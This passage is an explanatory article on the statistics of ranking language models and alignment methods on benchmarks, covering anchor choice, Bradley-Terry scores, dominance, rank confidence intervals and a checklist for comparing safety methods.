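Don-Yehiya and colleagues then calculated how many prompts it takes to detect a small difference between two models. Suppose that one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided sign test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

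$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

informative prompts. With o3 as the anchor, about 45% of prompts are informative, so the total is $617/0.45$, or 1,372 prompts. With o3 Mini it is 1,012. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

Even 1,372 prompts are too few for a ranking by win rate. That figure assumes a prompt is informative when one model loses slightly to o3 and another loses clearly, but a win rate treats both as losses. If all models lose on 500 of 750 prompts, at most a third of the prompts can affect the order, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 1,851 prompts. A test that uses the size of each preference needs fewer prompts than the sign test, 930 compared with 1,143 in the team's simulation for an average anchor.

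Researchers can check how informative an anchor is on a small sample before running the full evaluation. Estimates from only ten prompts and eight models had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. The right anchor depends on which models are being compared, because a model in the middle of one pool may be far stronger than every model in another.

### Round-robins and the Bradley-Terry model

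Xu and colleagues propose dropping the anchor and comparing every model with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. They combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Bradley-Terry scores are the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *OSCAR* (2026) describes combining pairwise judging with these scores as standard.

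The model assumes a strong form of independence from irrelevant alternatives. The odds that A beats B are $e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$, whatever other models are in the pool. Odds also multiply along a chain, so if A beats R with odds of 3 to 1 and R beats B with odds of 2 to 1, A must beat B with odds of 6 to 1. If this were true of real models, every anchor would give the same order apart from sampling error. In the data of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The model implies that GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

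When the assumption fails, the fitted strengths depend on the mix of opponents. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number $W_i$:

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = W_i$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. If two models have played each other and have faced the same other opponents equally often, the one with more wins gets the higher strength.

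Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 50%, and B beats C in 70%. No set of strengths fits these numbers, because A wins more often than it loses against B but does worse than B against C.

| Comparisons between A and B | Comparisons of each with C | Wins for A | Wins for B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 65 | 59 | A |
| 100 | 100 | 105 | 115 | B |

All the win rates are the same in both rows. B overtakes A once each has more than 50 comparisons with C.

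According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena) corrects for such imbalances by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. With this correction, the first row would give the same order as the second. But the correction can't remove the effect of including C in the pool. Without C, A would rank above B.

In a complete round-robin, all models face the same opponents equally often, so Bradley-Terry strengths give the same order as the mean win rate over the whole pool. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that the two mostly agreed in practice. A round-robin therefore removes the dependence on one anchor but brings back the dependence on the pool, including the advantage from weaker near-copies. The improvement comes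 from the additional opponents rather than from Bradley-Terry. With a single anchor, Bradley-Terry gives the same order as the win rate, because a higher win rate against the anchor always means a higher strength.

That improvement was modest. With length-controlled win rates, which adjust for judges' preference for longer answers, Xu and colleagues raised Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, this reduced the number of reversed pairs from 17 to 13 out of 190. Length control had a larger effect, reducing the reversed pairs under the AlpacaEval anchor from 35 to 17.

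They also propose a tournament called SWIM, which needs fewer comparisons than the full round-robin. Each new model first plays a random opponent and then those closest to it in estimated strength, about $\log_2 M$ opponents for a leaderboard of $M$ models. SWIM's rankings matched human rankings almost as well as the round-robin's did. However, the models face different opponents, so their order depends more on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

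A single strength score can also hide disagreement among voters. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two groups of voters that produce the same results for every pair among six models. In one group, every voter's favourite is among the top three models. In the other, 40% of voters like those three least. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models the same way for both groups.

### Removing models from Chatbot Arena

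The mix of opponents also changes when a leaderboard retires models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 243 public models on Chatbot Arena and found that the organisers had almost stopped sampling 205 of them without announcing it. The official list of retired models had 47 entries. Some of the team work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

Removing a model can distort a ranking because visitors' requests change over time, so the model's past results may no longer describe how it compares with the others. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, B beat D in 90% of comparisons on the first task and 20% on the second. The first thousand comparisons came mostly from the first task, and the next thousand increasingly from the second. When D was removed at the halfway point, B kept its favourable record against D and never faced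 it under the conditions that suited D. In the final order, B and C ranked higher and A lower than if D had stayed.

A second simulation limited which pairs of seven models could be compared, and the resulting ranking put the bottom four in the wrong order. Bradley-Terry strengths are well defined only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The simulations show how removals can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much the real leaderboard changed.

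### A lead of half a percentage point

A comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, shows what these problems mean for a claim that one DPO variant beats another. They introduce Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss. The aim is to stop training from settling on a model that has improved relative to its starting point but still prefers the worse answer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and nine other methods and reported the best results for CPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The leading methods were:

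| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.15% | 26.57% | 32.6% (30.7 to 35.0) |
| DPO | 24.60% | 25.09% | 28.9% (27.2 to 30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.48% | 25.91% | 30.0% (27.3 to 32.3) |

On AlpacaEval, CPO leads DPO by 0.55 points, equivalent to four or five of the 805 prompts. Even if CPO had won five prompts that DPO lost and the verdicts on the rest were identical, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 6%. The two models probably differed on many more prompts in both directions, which makes the lead even weaker evidence. The anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, is also much stronger than either model. If each verdict is treated as a plain win or loss, it must have beaten both on at least half the prompts, and those prompts don't help to separate them.

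DPO ranks second by raw win rate, but SimPO takes second place when the win rate is adjusted for length.

The Arena-Hard results are stronger. CPO leads DPO by 3.7 points, with a small gap between their intervals. It leads SimPO by 2.6 points, or 13 prompts out of 500, and their intervals overlap. CPO may still be better than SimPO, but these figures don't establish that. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary if the team trained each method again.

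Other choices changed the scores by more than CPO's lead on AlpacaEval. The original judge was no longer available for some later tests, so the team used GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 33.97% instead of 26.57%, but its answers were also shorter, so the new judge may not explain the whole change. With the same judge, the raw win rate ranged from 26.10% to 28.36% as the strength of CPO's margin varied between 0.20 and 0.40. The main results use 0.25, which scored highest on this same benchmark.

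Automatic judging is weakest in close comparisons of this kind. Gao and colleagues found that its agreement with human rankings drops sharply for systems of similar quality, and they mention versions fine-tuned from the same model as a common case.

A different experiment gives better support for CPO. Yang and colleagues first trained the starting model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the rest. CPO's raw win rate was 5.1 to 7.9 points higher than DPO's across the three cases. The smallest lead is about 41 prompts, which would be statistically significant no matter how much the two models' wins overlapped, if each verdict is again counted as a plain win or loss. The evidence that CPO beats DPO is therefore much stronger for a poor starting model than for an ordinary one.

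When researchers compare a new training method with a similar existing one, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using the newly trained model as the anchor. Here, the judge would compare CPO's answers directly with DPO's. This requires no more judgments than comparing both with GPT-4 Turbo, and every prompt on which the judge has a preference is informative. If the judge had a preference on all 805 prompts, the sign test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 54.4%.

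## Conclusions that survive a change of rule, of methods or of test sample

Some comparisons give the same result under every reasonable rule. One method dominates another if it scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In the invented table from the first section, A and B both dominate D, so D ranks last under all seven rules. Pairs like A and B are harder to rank because each method wins on at least one test, so the result can depend on the rule.

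### Dominance

Method A dominates method B if it scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Any weighted average with positive weights then ranks A higher, including the raw mean and the min-max mean, since normalisation only changes the weights. The Borda count also ranks A higher, because on every test A beats each rival that B beats, and on at least one test it beats B as well. Pairwise majority does the same, because A is ahead on at least one test and behind on none. The geometric and harmonic means agree as long as all scores are above zero. Ranking by the worst score can produce a tie, since (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) have the same minimum, but it can't rank B higher. Adding a third method doesn't change these results, because dominance depends only on the scores of A and B.

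Dominance settles few of the disputed comparisons. In the unlearning table of Dorna and colleagues, it orders only three of the 28 pairs, with SimNPO above UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO above IdkDPO. Those three pairs kept their order when Kwon and colleagues tested the same eight methods, if we rank the methods in both tables by the harmonic mean. Of the other 22 pairs that had an order in the first table, nine reversed. Three pairs are too few to prove much. With the corrected forgetting column, dominance orders more pairs, because SimNPO then dominates all seven rivals.

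Dominance in a table of measured scores can also be luck. If two methods are equally good and the errors on $m$ tests are independent, one will dominate the other with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

which is a half for two tests and an eighth for four. In Li's table SFT dominates SimPO, but its lead on MATH is 16 problems out of 5,000.

### The range of weights for which A beats B

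Where neither method dominates, a researcher can work out which weights favour each. Suppose A leads by $d_1$ on test 1, B leads by $d_2$ on test 2, and test 1 has weight $w$ out of a total of 1. A has the higher weighted average when

$$w\,d_1 > (1-w)\,d_2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w > \frac{d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

In the invented table both leads are ten points, so A leads when test 1 has more than half the weight. This also explains the reversals under the min-max mean, which sets the weights by the range of scores in the pool:

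| Method pool | Weight of test 1 under the min-max mean | First, of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | tie |
| A, B and D | 75% | A |
| A, B, C and D | 43% | B |

A reader who sees "A leads if test 1 has more than half the weight" can apply it whatever else is in the pool.

With three or more tests, it is easier to agree on limits for the weights and check whether the order holds throughout. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalises this as a weight family, the set of weightings that a benchmark's users may request. If each of the three aims in the unlearning table gets between 20% and 50% of the weight, only the six extreme weightings need checking, which give one aim 50%, another 30% and the last 20%. SimNPO has a higher weighted average than RMU in all six. It beats GradDiff in four, but GradDiff scores higher in the two that give forgetting 50%.

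A weight range applies only to weighted averages, and it can disadvantage methods that compromise between benchmarks. If two methods score (100, 0) and (0, 100), a third that scores (40, 40) is undominated but never has the highest weighted average.

### Rankings that leave some methods unranked

A partial ranking places one method above another only when the evidence settles which is better. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, recommend this approach unless the problem suggests a formula for combining the scores. The simplest version reports the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method dominates. With a large set of tests, the front often includes nearly every method.

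Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, get a shorter list from generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). They consider every utility function $u$ that turns a method's scores on a dataset into one number and meets two conditions. Better scores on all criteria must never lower the number, and where differences on a criterion are meaningful, a larger improvement must count for at least as much as a smaller one. A dominates B in this sense if, over $s$ datasets,

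$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} u(x_{Ak}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} u(x_{Bk}) \quad \text{for every such } u$$

where $x_{Ak}$ is the list of A's scores on dataset $k$. The GSD front contains the methods that no other method strictly dominates. An example from the paper, with accuracy and speed as the criteria, shows what this adds:

| Classifier | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
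|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Q | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier wins on two datasets, so both are on the Pareto front. But their results are the same four pairs in a different order, except that Q has a slow 0.99 where P has a slow 0.96. Q therefore has the higher average utility under any utility function, and only Q is on the GSD front. This holds only if the datasets are interchangeable draws from one population. Harmlessness and helpfulness are not interchangeable, so they would have to be separate criteria.

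Even this method can leave most pairs of classifiers unranked. On 80 datasets from OpenML, with accuracy and two running times as criteria, a simple decision tree dominated four of the other six classifiers, but in the remaining 17 of the 21 pairs neither classifier dominated the other. Three classifiers were on the GSD front, compared with all seven on the Pareto front. Jansen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for checking whether a new algorithm might improve on existing ones, rather than for finding the best one. They applied it to a classifier that one of them had helped to invent. On 62 datasets, they compared it with five established classifiers and could not rule out that each of them dominated it.

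Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used the same test to compare human writing with five methods of generating text with a language model. On 50 prompts, human writing had the best average on an automatic score and on both human raters' scores. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that none of the five methods dominates human writing, and that conclusion would lose significance if more than one prompt came from a different population. The averages also give a partial ranking of the five methods. The three sampling methods have no order among themselves, but all three dominate contrastive search, which dominates beam search.

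### Reversals that more questions would cure

Changing the aggregation rule can reverse the ranking of two methods even if every score is exact. Sampling noise can also reverse the ranking when the methods' true scores are close, but a larger test helps only with this second problem. To distinguish the two causes, researchers can redraw the test questions many times, allowing repeats, and recompute the ranking each time, a procedure called the bootstrap.

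*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses bootstrapping to compare model rankings on cybersecurity benchmarks whose scoring procedures had been inconsistent. Standardising the procedure on one benchmark moved Gemma-4 up six places (bootstrap interval three to seven) and Primus-Nemotron down seven (five to nine). Noise can't account for shifts of that size. However, neighbouring models often had overlapping intervals, so their exact order remained uncertain under either procedure.

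In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, the leader's average place over 2,000 redraws of the test items was 1.4 and the runner-up's was 1.7, so first place was not secure. Separate pairwise tests at the 1% level distinguished 55 of the 78 pairs of systems, but failed to distinguish one pair that was 4.7 points apart. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, likewise warn that five-point gaps may not survive resampling on a test of about a thousand questions. Rankings are less stable on shorter tests. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, cut 15 benchmarks to about 35% of their questions and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.69 between rankings from different draws, meaning that two draws disagreed about roughly 15% of pairs.

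Resampling the test questions does not measure the variation between training runs. The best recipe in *PolyRoute* scored between 95.7% and 96.9% across three random seeds. Alignment methods are also training recipes, so comparing them requires repeated training runs as well as enough questions.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a score gives a range of plausible true scores. One for a rank gives the places that a method could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals from tests between pairs of models. With 1 as the top place and $n$ models, the ends of the interval for model $i$ are

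$$\text{best}_i = 1 + \#\{\,j \text{ significantly better than } i\,\}, \qquad \text{worst}_i = n - \#\{\,j \text{ significantly worse than } i\,\}$$

If three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, that model could rank anywhere from fourth to sixth.

Score intervals don't directly show how certain a model's rank is. Two models' score intervals may overlap even though one reliably does better on the same questions, and a model with a wide score interval may still have a clear rank if no rival is close. Rank intervals depend on which models are compared. The method corrects for the number of comparisons, so adding a model can make a significant lead insignificant. But it can't reverse the lead or make an insignificant one significant, as adding a near-copy did under the Nemenyi test.

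The width of the intervals depends heavily on what counts as one observation. In the study, 15 models answered 100 questions from each of 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt. The test statistic for two models is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n_u}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between them, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference across units, and $n_u$ is the number of units. The average difference is the same in all three analyses:

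| Unit | Number | The conclusion extends to | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | these questions and wordings only | one place per model |
| One prompt wording | 100 | new wordings, same subjects | clearly separate |
| One subject | 57 | new subjects | overlapping |

With subjects as units, any of three models could have been fourth, because the models differed more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. The smaller number of units doesn't explain this, since a random 57 of the 100 wordings still gave clear separation. The apparent certainty in the first row also matters little in practice if a difference under two percentage points is unimportant. When Neuhof and Benjamini tested for differences larger than that, the intervals overlapped in all three analyses. They also found 27 subjects on which the models were almost indistinguishable.

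Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true value for a model chosen in advance. Someone who picks out the winner after seeing the ranking needs wider intervals, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct at once. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) draws the same distinction for rankings that vary by prompt.

Using the spread of ranks across bootstrap redraws as the interval is simpler but can mislead. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), when some models were exactly equal, only 66% of these intervals contained all the places those models could share, compared with 98% of intervals from pairwise tests.

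That paper also predicts a model's rank on a new test from its ranks on existing ones. By its formula, a 90% prediction interval runs from first place to last unless there are at least 19 existing tests. A safety paper with four tests has far too few, and its tests are rarely a random sample. Such a paper's intervals can cover new questions of the same kinds, but not tests with new aims.

### Why more tests may not help

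Adding tests reduces noise in an average only to the extent that they supply new information. If the differences between two methods have equal variance on each of $m$ tests and every pair of tests has correlation $\rho$, the average is as precise as one over

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. At a correlation of 0.3, seven tests are worth 2.5 independent ones, 57 are worth 3.2, and no number is worth more than 3.3.

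Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is why large benchmarks still give fragile rankings. Oh compared pairs of top models on each of ten leaderboards and checked whether each win by mean score was fragile. A win counted as fragile if the winner led on no more than 60% of the tests, if its lead was small compared with the variation between tests, or if removing a fifth of the tests or fewer could reverse the order. Between 39% and 75% of wins were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. On MMLU, the rate was about the same with seven subjects as with 57.

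That last result is weaker evidence of correlation than Oh suggests. If a model is better on 55% of all possible subjects, testing more subjects will measure that percentage more precisely but won't raise it, even if the subjects are independent. The result does show that if the results are split, adding more tests of the same mixed kind won't produce a clear winner.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, directly measures dependence between test items. Its 1,200 comparisons come in groups of six that share background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, equivalent to having about 740 to 970 independent comparisons. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, so dependence doesn't always change the conclusion.

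Related tests also distort the weights in safety tables. With three sets of jailbreak prompts and one test of over-refusal, safety gets three quarters of the weight in a plain average. Averaging the scores within each aim first avoids this.

### A procedure for comparing safety methods

Apart from repeated training runs, most of these steps cost little computing time:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the tests, the rule, the weights, any minimum scores and the way of choosing among trained versions of each method. Fix the reference points too, preferably at values that don't depend on the pool.
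2. Publish the full table of raw scores, with the number of questions and training runs. Results for each question let other people run paired tests.
3. List the pairs in which one method dominates. For the leading methods, give the range of weights under which each comes first.
4. Recompute the ranking under several rules, including an average, a rule that limits offsetting and a rule that uses only ranks.
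5. Leave out each method, baseline and test in turn, and recompute.
6. Report confidence intervals for the main differences and for ranks, and say what the unit is.
7. Report which conclusions survive, and attach a condition to those that don't.

For a table with 11 methods and four criteria, step 5 takes 15 recalculations per rule. It would have shown that Scissorhands falls in SPQR when EraseDiff is removed, and that SimNPO drops from first to sixth in the unlearning table when privacy is removed. Removing one method or criterion at a time would have missed RECE's fall from first place in SPQR, which happens only when several methods are removed at once, so it is worth removing related methods together, such as all the variants of one algorithm.

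For the invented table, the procedure would show that A and B are both better than D, and that A is better than B only for someone who cares more about test 1. These findings are less exciting than a claim to be state of the art. When a method's lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh suggests saying that it "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting its win rate and the size of its lead.

### Objections

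A partial ranking may not identify a single best model, so a company that has to release one can weight the benchmarks by its own priorities and choose the method with the highest average. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models and objects only to treating them as proof of superiority. If the data don't show which of the leading models is best, a shortlist may be enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) certifies a model as one of the top $k$ when the worst place in its rank interval is $k$ or better. The company can then choose from the shortlist by cost or speed.

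Running many checks also gives researchers more results to choose from. Seven rules and 15 omissions produce over a hundred rankings, and an author could print only the five that favour the new method. Fixing one main analysis in advance and publishing all the others removes most of that freedom. Critics can also abuse the checks by demanding that a conclusion survive every possible rule. Unless one method dominates, some set of weights will always reverse the order. The checks should include only rules and weights that someone would defend for the purpose at hand.

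All the rules start from the same scores, and this seems the hardest objection to answer. If a judge model wrongly rates long answers as safe, a method that writes at length may beat its rivals under every rule and after every omission. *RankShift* (2026) measures how much scoring can matter, using 16 models that convert documents to text. Changing the format of the reference answers and the way of matching them to the models' output reversed the order of up to 35.8% of model pairs and replaced three of the top five models. When the benchmark compared whole pages instead of matching segments, changing the format reversed only 10%. Recalculating the rankings from one set of scores would not have revealed these changes. Safety researchers would have to score at least a sample of the answers again, with a different judge or by hand.
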